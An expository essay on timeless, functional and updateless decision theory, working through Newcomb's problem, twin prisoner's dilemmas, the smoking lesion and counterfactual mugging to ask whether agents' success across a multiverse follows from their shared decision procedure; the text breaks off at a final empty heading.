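# Timeless decision theory and whether an agent's success across the multiverse follows from its values

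## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketched it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) and developed it at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He argues that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation runs. Suppose that reality is very large, and that many of its worlds contain agents with the same values and the same way of deciding. If Yudkowsky is right, these agents all run one computation and act on its single output. How often their values succeed across all the worlds then looks much more like a consequence of their shared procedure and the worlds they encounter than a collection of individual achievements.

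In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's choice is the output of a computation.
2. In a large enough reality, the same computation runs in many places.
3. The output of a computation is a fact of logic, so it is the same in every one of those places.
4. How agents of that kind fare across worlds therefore follows from their decision procedure and the worlds they meet.
5. So success belongs to the policy they share before it belongs to any individual among them.

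The chain as a whole is a reconstruction from several writers. Yudkowsky argues for steps 1 and 3. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, comes closest to making the first four steps together in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines an agent that treats the physical universe as a program with the agent's own algorithm somewhere inside it. The agent chooses its output by working out how that program, and every other program it cares about, would run as a result. Step 4 turns this advice about choosing into a claim about how well such agents do. Neither writer takes step 5, which concerns credit rather than what depends on what. Someone could accept the first four steps and still want a separate principle to show that a procedure deserves credit for what follows from it.

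### What "the same computation" means

Step 1 requires decisions to have a structure that somebody could, in principle, write down. Yudkowsky argues that they do because people predict one another's choices all the time. For example, they know that a passer-by is more likely to pick up a $50 bill than a $1 bill. They could not make such predictions if decisions had no structure.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on the meaning of "same". Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by 987", which returns different results for different numbers, from a computation, such as "678 × 987", which includes its inputs and so has only one output, 669,186. Two calculators that run this computation correctly will both show that number, even if one is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune. Radiation might garble one calculator's display, but it wouldn't change the product. Step 3 requires only that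 the output is fixed. Nobody has to know it in advance, and an agent that is still deciding does not.

This distinction raises a problem for the argument, though. Two agents can share every value and habit of thought but observe different things, and so run different computations. Step 3 then gives no reason to expect them to make the same choice.

A decision procedure is the rule or computation that takes an agent's values and information and returns a choice, such as a commuter's rule of reading the forecast and cycling unless rain is likely. A policy is a complete plan that says what the agent does for every observation it might make. A commuter's policy might be to cycle if it is dry, take the bus if it is wet, and stay at home if it snows. Two commuters in different cities can follow the same policy and travel differently on the same day. The credit in step 5 goes to the policy because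 agents in worlds with different weather share a plan even where their acts differ.

Steps 4 and 5 of the argument fit updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's proposal, better than they fit TDT, which supplied the slogan. According to LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory*, a reference page on a discussion forum about rationality, a TDT agent updates on what it has observed before it calculates expected utility. It therefore ignores whatever its policy gains on other branches of events. A UDT agent chooses the policy that would be best as judged before it observes anything.

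### Two older rules for choosing

Most decision theory starts from expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of a $50 prize has an expected value of 50 cents. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds the condition that the states of the world used in the calculation must be independent of the act. Two schools disagree about what kind of independence that should be.

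Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The probabilities of outcomes depend on the act chosen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that this dependence is causal "rather than merely evidential". Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* opens with the example of voting. One candidate has 50,220 votes and the other has 50,833. One more vote for the trailing candidate would not change the winner, so an economist who looks only at such effects may call voting irrational.

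Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn that it had chosen. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented medical case about chewing gum. A certain gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them like gum. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among people with the gene, and from 11 to 8 per cent among people without it. But learning that a friend has started chewing gum is bad news, because it suggests that she has the gene. An agent who reasons this way about its own choice avoids gum and loses the protection. Yudkowsky considers this an objection to EDT, although some of the theory's defenders reply that an EDT agent would chew gum.

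### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

The two rules conflict most sharply in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A superintelligent Predictor offers a person two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor has already forecast the choice. If it expected the person to take only box B, it put the million inside. Otherwise, it left box B empty. The Predictor has since left, so the contents can no longer change. In Yudkowsky's version, the person has also watched a thousand earlier games, and the Predictor forecast every one correctly.

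A causal reasoner assigns some probability *q* to the million already being in box B. Taking only box B is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Nothing the reasoner does now can change *q*, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

An evidential reasoner treats its choice as evidence of what is in box B. If the Predictor's accuracy is *p*, taking box B alone has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The evidential reasoner therefore takes box B alone whenever *p* is above 0.5005. An agent who follows TDT also takes box B alone, because it treats the forecast and the choice as outputs of the same computation.

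The second case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The two players sit in separate rooms, have identical information and cannot communicate. Each cares only about its own payoff. Each receives 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 6 and the cooperator receives nothing.

Let *q* now be the probability that the copy cooperates, and hold it fixed, as a causal reasoner does. Cooperating is worth 5*q* and defecting is worth 6*q* + (1 − *q*), or 5*q* + 1, so defecting is better by one point whatever the value of *q*. But an exact copy with identical information will do whatever the agent does. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 1. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also attributes the disagreement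 to the kind of probability used, since the cooperative act has the higher expected utility with conditional probabilities and the uncooperative act has the higher expected utility with causal probabilities.

Horwich contrasts the two rules in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*. One is to act only for the sake of what we might bring about, and the other is to act because the act is highly correlated with something desirable. He argues that intuitions from familiar decisions do not settle which is right.

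The two cases do establish that values alone cannot determine success. Every player in them wants a larger payoff. As Yudkowsky points out, causal and evidential agents don't disagree about goals, but they assign different probabilities to the consequences of their acts. A causal population and an evidential one with identical values would therefore leave Newcomb's game with very different sums of money. If success across worlds follows from anything about the agents, it follows from both their values and their way of deciding.

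### What counts as a multiverse

In step 2, a multiverse is any reality large enough to contain many worlds or regions with agents like us, whatever the underlying physics. The physicist Max Tegmark sorts proposed multiverses into four levels in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009).

Level I is just more space. According to Tegmark, the theory of cosmic inflation predicts an infinite universe in which every initial arrangement of matter occurs somewhere. Each reader would then have an identical copy about 10^(10^29) metres away. In a magazine article, Tegmark calls this the "least controversial type" of multiverse, but it is still inferred from theory, since nobody could observe a region that far away. At Level II, some regions have different physical constants or kinds of particle.

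Level III consists of the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Tegmark thinks these branches add nothing qualitatively new to the first two levels. At Level IV, every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai proposes Level IV as the default setting for a general decision theory, because nobody can rule it out and because an agent might care about mathematical structures directly. He admits that the proposal leaves large problems open, including how to turn vague human preferences into exact preferences over mathematical structures.

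The argument doesn't need most of this. The philosophical case for cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent goes back to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld applies it to a large universe or multiverse "of some sort". He leaves the sort open because his argument depends on civilisations elsewhere containing agents similar enough to cooperate with. Step 2 also requires many similar agents, wherever they are. The kind of multiverse matters more when adding up results, because quantum branches come with weights and regions of infinite space have no equally obvious ones.

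It is harder to say how similar the agents must be. Exact copies satisfy step 2 trivially, but most people who ask whether their values will succeed elsewhere aren't thinking of copies 10^(10^29) metres away. In the discussion under his 2009 post, Yudkowsky suggests that even AI designers in distant parts of reality who discuss the same questions with the same logic already form one correlated group, meaning that their choices vary together because their decision procedures are similar. He adds that his understanding of these matters is "still shaky".

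### Three meanings of success

Step 4 is about how agents "fare", and that word covers at least three different quantities.

One is success in this world: what the agent in front of us actually achieves. Another is average success. Take a policy π, give each world *w* a weight *m*(*w*) so that the weights sum to 1, and let *u*(π, *w*) be the value that agents with that policy achieve in world *w*. Average success is then

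A(π) = Σ *m*(*w*) × *u*(π, *w*), summed over all worlds.

The last is success as a share of all worlds, meaning the total weight of the worlds in which *u*(π, *w*) reaches a threshold for success.

The three can disagree badly. For example, a cautious policy might yield 5 in every world, while a bold one yields 1,000 in one world out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. The bold policy has the better average, 10 against 5. If success means getting at least 5, the cautious policy succeeds in every world and the bold one in 1 per cent of them. An observer in the one world where the bold policy succeeds sees only the 1,000, and might well draw the wrong lesson about boldness. The share of worlds in which a policy succeeds also depends on how common the agents are. If only one world in a thousand contains anybody with the values in question, even a flawless policy succeeds in no more than 0.1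 per cent of all worlds.

Both formal measures depend on the worlds as well as the policy, and the choice of worlds can decide the result. Evidential agents tend to end up far richer than causal agents where Newcomb problems are common, and they cite this wealth against causal theorists in the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, replies that this wealth does not vindicate EDT, because the success does not generalise to other kinds of world. The same caution applies to step 4, because a policy has a success rate only relative to a set of worlds and a way of weighting them, and the agents who follow the policy did not choose either.

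Whether step 5 is correct depends on what a choice determines. There are three main positions. On the logical view, a choice settles the output of a computation wherever it runs, so success across worlds should be credited first to the shared procedure. On the evidential view, a choice is evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere, so an agent can weigh their successes when it decides without claiming to have produced them. On the causal view, an agent is responsible only for what it causes, so success across the multiverse is a sum of separate achievements, however similar the agents are.

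## The logical view: choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky reaches the logical view by adding one element to the standard mathematics of cause and effect, which already distinguishes between observing the world and changing it.

### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causes with graphs in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. Yudkowsky introduces the method with the example of a slippery pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement is more likely to be slippery.

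Anyone who draws this graph is committed to a testable claim about probabilities. The chance of any full combination of values must be a product with one factor for each node, and each factor may mention only that node's direct causes:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The vertical bar means "given". In Yudkowsky's example, the chance of summer is 25 per cent, a summer day is dry 80 per cent of the time, and the sprinkler is on 30 per cent of the time in summer. The pavement is wet 99 per cent of the time when the sprinkler is on without rain, and a wet pavement is slippery 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 4.8 per cent that it is summer, the day is dry, the sprinkler is on, and the pavement is wet and slippery.

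Seeing a wet pavement should make someone think rain more likely, but emptying a bucket over the pavement should not. To work out the effects of making the pavement wet, Pearl performs surgery on the causal graph by deleting the arrows that lead into "wet", setting that node by hand and recomputing only what lies downstream. He writes this operation as do(wet). P(rain | wet) is higher than P(rain), but P(rain | do(wet)) equals P(rain).

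An evidential agent treats its own act as an observation, while a causal agent treats it as an intervention on the world. In Newcomb's problem, say the Predictor examines a player's state of mind at 7 a.m. and the player chooses at 8 a.m. In a causal graph of the problem, one arrow runs from the state of mind to the forecast, which determines what goes into box B, and another runs to the choice. A causal player deletes the arrow into the choice, so in the remaining graph box B is equally likely to be full whichever option the player takes.

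### The missing node

Yudkowsky argues that this graph is incomplete. A causal graph gives correct predictions only if the leftover uncertainty at each node is independent of that at every other node. Statisticians call this the Markov condition.

He illustrates how a graph can fail the condition by imagining that he rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. At each place a colleague rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number on the slip must be at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. A graph with no link between the totals leaves out this dependence. Adding a node for the number on the slips corrects the graph, and anyone who has read a slip can learn nothing more about one total from the other.

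The same repair fails for the two calculators that multiply 678 by 987. Suppose an observer has inspected every transistor in both machines but hasn't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of 50 per cent. She already knows every physical cause of what the screens will show. On a standard reading of the graph, her remaining uncertainties about the two screens should therefore be independent, and she should assign a 25 per cent probability to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. A bet that pays $100 on this combination would be worth $25 to her. Yudkowsky points out that nobody in her position would pay even ten cents for it.

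She doesn't know the answer to a piece of arithmetic, so Yudkowsky gives the product its own node, with an arrow to each screen. Nobody can observe this node directly, but either screen or a pocket calculator reveals its value. The node stands for the observer's ignorance of a logical fact, and he adds it because that ignorance behaves like uncertainty about a cause. He warns against reading the arrows as a physical influence of numbers on the screens.

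His second change is to represent an agent's own decision in the same way. He imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer and can therefore be copied exactly. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m. and take the copy through Newcomb's problem. They put the million in box B only if the copy takes box B alone. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. Yudkowsky draws a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's. A third arrow runs from the copy's choice to box B.

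An onlooker would need something like this graph to predict the game. Yudkowsky describes a causal decision theorist called Bob who has watched a thousand games. When Bob sees another player take only box B, he correctly expects the box to hold a million dollars. On his own turn, he assumes that the contents of the box have nothing to do with his choice, although the same assumption would have made his predictions wrong in the games he watched. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

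### From the graph to a choice

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the outline of a procedure for choosing with such a graph. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Build a causal graph of the situation. Include a node for the output of the agent's own decision computation, with a path of arrows to every process that runs the computation or depends on its result.
2. Fill in what the agent knows about the starting state of the computation, such as its goals and beliefs. This accounts for outside influences on the decision and leaves only the output open.
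3. Set the output node to one of the available options and recompute everything downstream. Do the same for each of the other options.
4. Calculate the expected value of the resulting world in each case.
5. Return the option with the highest expected value.

As a formula, the agent's choice is

argmax over *A* of Σ *U*(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of the universe)

Here *A* is an option, *O* is an outcome and *U*(*O*) is its value. The sum runs over all outcomes. The boxed arrow means "if the first were true, the second would be true", and "argmax" picks the option with the largest total.

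"This computation" is the calculation that the agent is carrying out. This isn't circular, because the agent needs only a node that stands for the output, and it can have one without knowing the output's value. A harder problem is that a fixed computation has only one possible output, so every option except one describes a logically impossible world. Nobody has a general account of how to reason about such worlds. Yudkowsky replies that a TDT agent doesn't know which options are impossible until it has finished deciding. Bob, by contrast, imagines a world that he could already recognise as impossible, because one computation gives two different answers in it.

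The procedure is the same whether the output node has arrows to two places or to a billion. Step 3 changes all of those places together, and step 4 counts the consequences in every world the agent cares about. This makes TDT relevant to success across a multiverse, without requiring one copy to help another or a signal to pass between worlds.

### Three rules in one notation

Yudkowsky put off a formal statement of the algorithm in his 2010 paper because he wanted to justify some additional steps first. The fullest statement came seven years later and under a new name. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should ask which output of its decision function, meaning its decision procedure treated as a fixed piece of mathematics, would lead to the best outcome. They set out functional decision theory (FDT) beside its two rivals:

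EDT(*P*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* is the agent's probabilities, *x* is what it has observed, and *a* is an available act. *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value of *V* given whatever follows the bar. OBS and ACT are the variables for the agent's observation and physical act in its model. *G* is a graph of dependencies. For a causal agent, *G* contains only causal links, but an FDT agent also needs logical and mathematical links.

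In the last formula, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) appears twice with different meanings. On the left it is the act the agent chooses. Inside the brackets it names a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of the agent's decision function for those inputs. An FDT agent performs surgery on that output, rather than on its act as a causal agent does.

### Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate Predictor

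In an FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, the output node has an arrow to the agent's act and another to the Predictor's forecast. If the agent sets the node to "take box B alone", the box is full with probability 0.99. If it sets the node to "take both", the box is full with probability 0.01. The expected values are

- box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

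The agent takes only box B. An evidential agent gets the same two figures by treating its act as evidence. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for taking only box B, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) A causal agent still calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

An FDT agent can work out that it will take one box, so it should be 99 per cent sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it still shouldn't take the extra thousand, because it can't evaluate that option while holding everything else fixed. To imagine taking both boxes, it has to imagine its decision function returning "take both", and a good Predictor would have foreseen that and left box B empty.

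Yudkowsky gives two further reasons to distrust the causal calculation. If the Predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games, a causal player who hasn't yet worked out its own decision might put the chance of a full box at 63 per cent whatever it does. If a third button took both boxes and also staked $100 on a bet that pays $500 if box B is full, the player would expect to gain $215 from the bet. But it would lose the $100, because the Predictor leaves the box empty for players who take both. A causal player can avoid this mistake only if it knows its decision before making it.

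The other case concerns information. In 10 per cent of games the Predictor fills box B after seeing what the player does, and in the rest it relies on a forecast. A causal player who doesn't know which kind of game this is takes only box B, because a one-in-ten chance of directly causing a million-dollar payment outweighs $1,000. The player gets the million in either kind of game. But suppose a friend offers, before the Predictor makes any forecast, to tell the player which kind of game it will be. If the friend says that the Predictor will rely on a forecast, the player will take both boxes. The Predictor will foresee this and leave box B empty, so the player will get only $1,000. A causal player would therefore pay the friend to keep quiet. Yudkowsky considers it a bad sign for any theory of rational choice if an agent following it would pay to avoid learning a true and relevant fact. Causal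 theorists reply that the game merely rewards irrational people.

### The exact twin

An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with an exact twin. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

The graph has one output node, with an arrow to each prisoner's choice. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, which is worth 3 to the agent. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which is worth 1. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it doesn't care at all about its twin.

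A causal agent still defects, because it holds the twin's choice fixed. But the payoffs of 5 and 0 arise only if the twins choose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare changing the act alone to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048, when the sum is 7,336.

Real opponents are seldom exact twins. Yudkowsky allows for this by adding a variable to the graph for whether the other party runs the agent's computation at all. Suppose that the other prisoner does so with probability *r*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *s* regardless of what the agent does. The expected payoffs are

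- cooperate: 3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*s*
- defect: *r* + (1 − *r*)(5*s* + (1 − *s*))

If unrelated prisoners always defect (*s* = 0), cooperation is better once *r* is above one third. If they always cooperate, *r* must be above one half, because defecting against them gains more. TDT therefore still favors cooperation when there is considerable doubt about the twin, but this depends on an estimate of *r*.

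### The smoking lesion

TDT and EDT agree in both cases so far, but they disagree about the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agent can't tell whether it has the lesion.

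Yudkowsky and Soares use a simple model in which people with the lesion smoke and people without it don't. A naive evidential agent then calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. So it refrains, giving up the $1,000 without changing its chance of cancer, whereas a causal agent smokes.

An FDT agent smokes too, but its calculation takes more care. The lesion changes what people want, so people with it run a different decision function from people without it. The agent is deciding what the smoking-lover's function should return, and it doesn't know whether that function controls its body. Suppose that it puts its chance of having the lesion at 50 per cent, and that people without the lesion refrain. Then

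- smoke: 0.5 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500
- refrain: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

The chance of having the lesion is the same in both lines because no arrow runs from the output node to the lesion. Smoking has an expected value $500 higher than not smoking, and this difference is the probability of having the lesion times the value of smoking.

The chewing-gum gene has the same structure. Yudkowsky calls such cases Solomon's Problem, after an older version about King Solomon. He supposes that people without the gene run an evidential computation and avoid gum, while people with it run some other computation and chew. The gene determines which computation a person runs, but not what either computation returns. If the second computation returned "avoid gum", everyone with the gene would avoid gum, but they would still have the gene and more of them would get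 abscesses. An evidential agent wrongly imagines that it alone gives up gum while everyone else who reasons the same way keeps chewing.

This answers a challenge from 1969, when Nozick asked people who take one box to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like Solomon's. Yudkowsky also offers a test that a causal theorist can accept. Before the Predictor makes its forecast, a causal agent would bind itself to take only box B, because doing so would cause the Predictor to fill the box, but it would have no reason to bind itself to avoid gum.

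Even so, the smoking lesion is a poor example. If everyone in the population were an evidential agent, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them from smoking would disappear. Some evidential theorists also reply that an agent who notices its own craving learns nothing more about the lesion by giving in to it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

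They prefer a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor that never lies knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. She receives the letter. An evidential agent pays, since paying would prove that the house is sound. An FDT agent sees that its response can't affect the termites. If their prior probability is *t*, someone who would pay expects to lose $1,000,000 × *t* + $1,000 × (1 − *t*), and someone who would refuse expects to lose only $1,000,000 × *t*. The FDT agent therefore refuses, as does a causal agent. Noticing one's own cravings doesn't help an evidential agent here, so this case is a stronger argument against EDT than the lesion.

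### What makes a link logical

All these verdicts depend on distinguishing a shared computation from other reasons two things might match. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both pink by coincidence. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink. An agent would gain nothing by adjusting its choices to fit a coincidence like this.

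A shared cause does link two events, but the link stops being informative once an observer knows the cause. After somebody has read the slip in the envelope, the total in Mongolia provides no further information about the total on Neptune. Likewise, anyone who knew whether a person had the lesion could learn nothing more about cancer from watching that person smoke. But a shared computation still links the two screens after an observer has examined every physical detail of both calculators, as long as she hasn't done the arithmetic herself.

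Two systems can run the same computation without sharing a history. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe that return the same sum, perhaps because humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently. Agents in distant worlds of a multiverse may likewise have no common cause that could explain why they choose alike. If their choices still depend on the output of one computation, that dependence must be logical.

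Agents who observe different things run different computations, a difficulty the first section left open. Yudkowsky responds that many such differences don't affect the answer. He imagines a Predictor that simulates Andy in a million rooms with walls of every colour except green, and finds that 999 in every 1,000 of these Andys take only box B. The Predictor can then be confident that the real Andy, whose walls are green, will do the same, provided that Andy doesn't know the significance of the colour. Different methods can also give the same result, as when the young Gauss summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time and still got 5,050. So the computations don't need to match in every detail, although neither example shows how much difference is too much.

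### From TDT to FDT

In 2010, Yudkowsky handled imperfect predictions by drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast, and admitted that his reasoning was "somewhat ad-hoc". In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares instead define a general relation called subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent in effect contains a copy of that agent, so the forecast and the agent's choice depend on the same function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of this relation. For example, if a clerk writes down whatever the calculator in Paris shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively.

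Yudkowsky and Soares also changed how an agent handles what it sees. An FDT agent uses an observation to pick out which output variable to set, rather than to update its probabilities as a TDT agent does, so it can still take account of worlds where it would have seen something else. In the version they prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy. FDT omits the extra steps that Yudkowsky had planned for the TDT algorithm, which drew on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's test of whether a decision still looks right once the agent expects to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the graph of logical dependence, and how to discover it remains unsolved.

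Neither version wins every game. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* limits its claim to problems where the payoff depends on the agent's decision and not on the algorithm that produced it. A commenter tested that limit with a tournament. A person submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma in a pool with two TDT programs that have access to her submission. Mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. If she submits a causal program, each TDT program has an even chance of meeting that program or the other TDT program. Its expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The causal program defects and gets 6, whereas a submitted TDT program would have earned 5.

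Yudkowsky replied that the example falls outside the class he had in mind, because the TDT programs respond to how the newcomer decides as well as to what it does. He still found the dilemma interesting and conceded that such contests raise open problems. The reply is consistent, but it makes TDT's record depend on which problems the class includes.

The 2017 paper similarly sets apart "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They have no formal definition of fairness, though, and one of their examples shows why it is hard to define. If someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does, the original always loses, even though the punishment depends only on what the agent does.

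In fair problems, a group can succeed or fail together because of how its members decide. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who must each choose, separately, whether to spend $1,000 on access to a voting booth. If all ten vote, each receives $1,000,000. Ten causal agents who know that the others are also causal agents don't vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. Ten FDT agents recognise that they all reason the same way, so they all vote and each gains $999,000. The two groups want the same thing and face the same prices, and one member's vote doesn't cause another's in either group.

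## How success could follow from an agent's values

The ten voters take part in one election, so their votes add to the same count. Agents in separate worlds of a multiverse have no common count and can't causally affect one another. Anyone who claims that these agents' success depends on a shared procedure has to explain how a single output of that procedure can have consequences in many worlds. Dai offers an explanation in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

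### What follows from an output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which he calls S. S can read its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. What difference does it make if S returns Y for that input rather than some other output?

Dai starts with programs as mathematical objects. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X receives the output Y, and the rest of its run may depend on Y. Dai calls these effects the "computational consequences" of Y. The broader class of "logical consequences" also includes effects on programs that never call S but whose runs still depend on what S returns. For example, a program might call a differently written subroutine that always returns the same output as S, one that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that matches S on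 some inputs but not others.

The physical universe is one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. An agent that is unsure which program its universe is can list the candidates as P1, P2, P3 and so on. Let E1, E2, E3 and so on be complete histories of how those programs run. The agent's values are a utility function U over whole combinations of histories. For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over the combinations, and it returns the output that maximises

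Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …)

U contains the agent's values, P_Y contains its beliefs, the programs are the worlds, and the procedure is to take the maximum. Together, these four determine the output and whatever depends on it in every world where S runs. But P_Y is only the agent's opinion about how the programs would run. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies P_Y and leaves open how it would work.

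He also points out that a probability for each program and a utility for each history can represent an agent's preferences if its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. Someone could read those probabilities as measures of how much the agent cares about each world. The weights used to count success would then be part of the agent's values too. That reading brings the argument closer to its conclusion, but it also means that an agent that cared only about worlds where things go well could claim a perfect record. The share of worlds in which a policy succeeds is informative only if the weights come from somewhere other than the agent's preferences.

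Dai's formula leaves open whether P_Y describes what an output causes or only what it is evidence for. According to LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory*, Dai meant UDT to be much closer in spirit to EDT than to CDT. He declined to co-author the FDT paper because it described logical dependence as a kind of causality.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, describes a game in which an agent following Dai's rule would act differently from one following TDT. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails. It asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She knew nothing of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

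Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged after the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100.

Dai writes the game as a program that runs once for each side of the coin and gives the agent $100 to begin with. An agent that would pay ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse keeps its $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950. Paying can be better even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. It costs $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to the chance of the reward on heads brings in an average of $50. Paying is therefore better whenever it raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

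A TDT agent updates before it calculates, so it sees only the cost of paying, and the LessWrong page counts this game as a failure of TDT. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that causal and evidential agents refuse to pay and UDT agents pay, but that TDT's answer is apparently undefined, because Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the game recurs.

An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence, as Dai's second example shows. Somebody draws ten balls from an urn, five red and five white, without putting any back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Over all 10! possible orders, about 3.6 million, the best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those that remain. After one red ball has come out, that is 4/9. An agent that updated on every draw would give the same answers.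 The two methods lead to different choices in Nesov's game because what the agent would do on tails affects what it receives on heads.

In a postscript, Nesov supposes that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe. Almost everybody who would pay is then $100 poorer, and almost nobody collects. If a quantum event decides the toss instead, agents who would pay are $10,000 richer in half the branches by weight. A UDT agent whose prior gave heads and tails equal chances pays in both versions. A policy can therefore be the best one by an agent's prior and still leave agents worse off on average across the worlds that exist. The multiverse argument needs cases like the quantum toss, where the other outcomes really happen to someone.

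The prior matters in another way. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) traces the two figures of 0.5 to Omega's report that the coin was fair. A commenter on Nesov's post invents a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent has a probability *p* of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. Another commenter replies that a third predictor who rewards the opposite disposition is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about probabilities, and two UDT agents who both want only money could disagree about it and follow opposite policies.

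### Choosing the policy first

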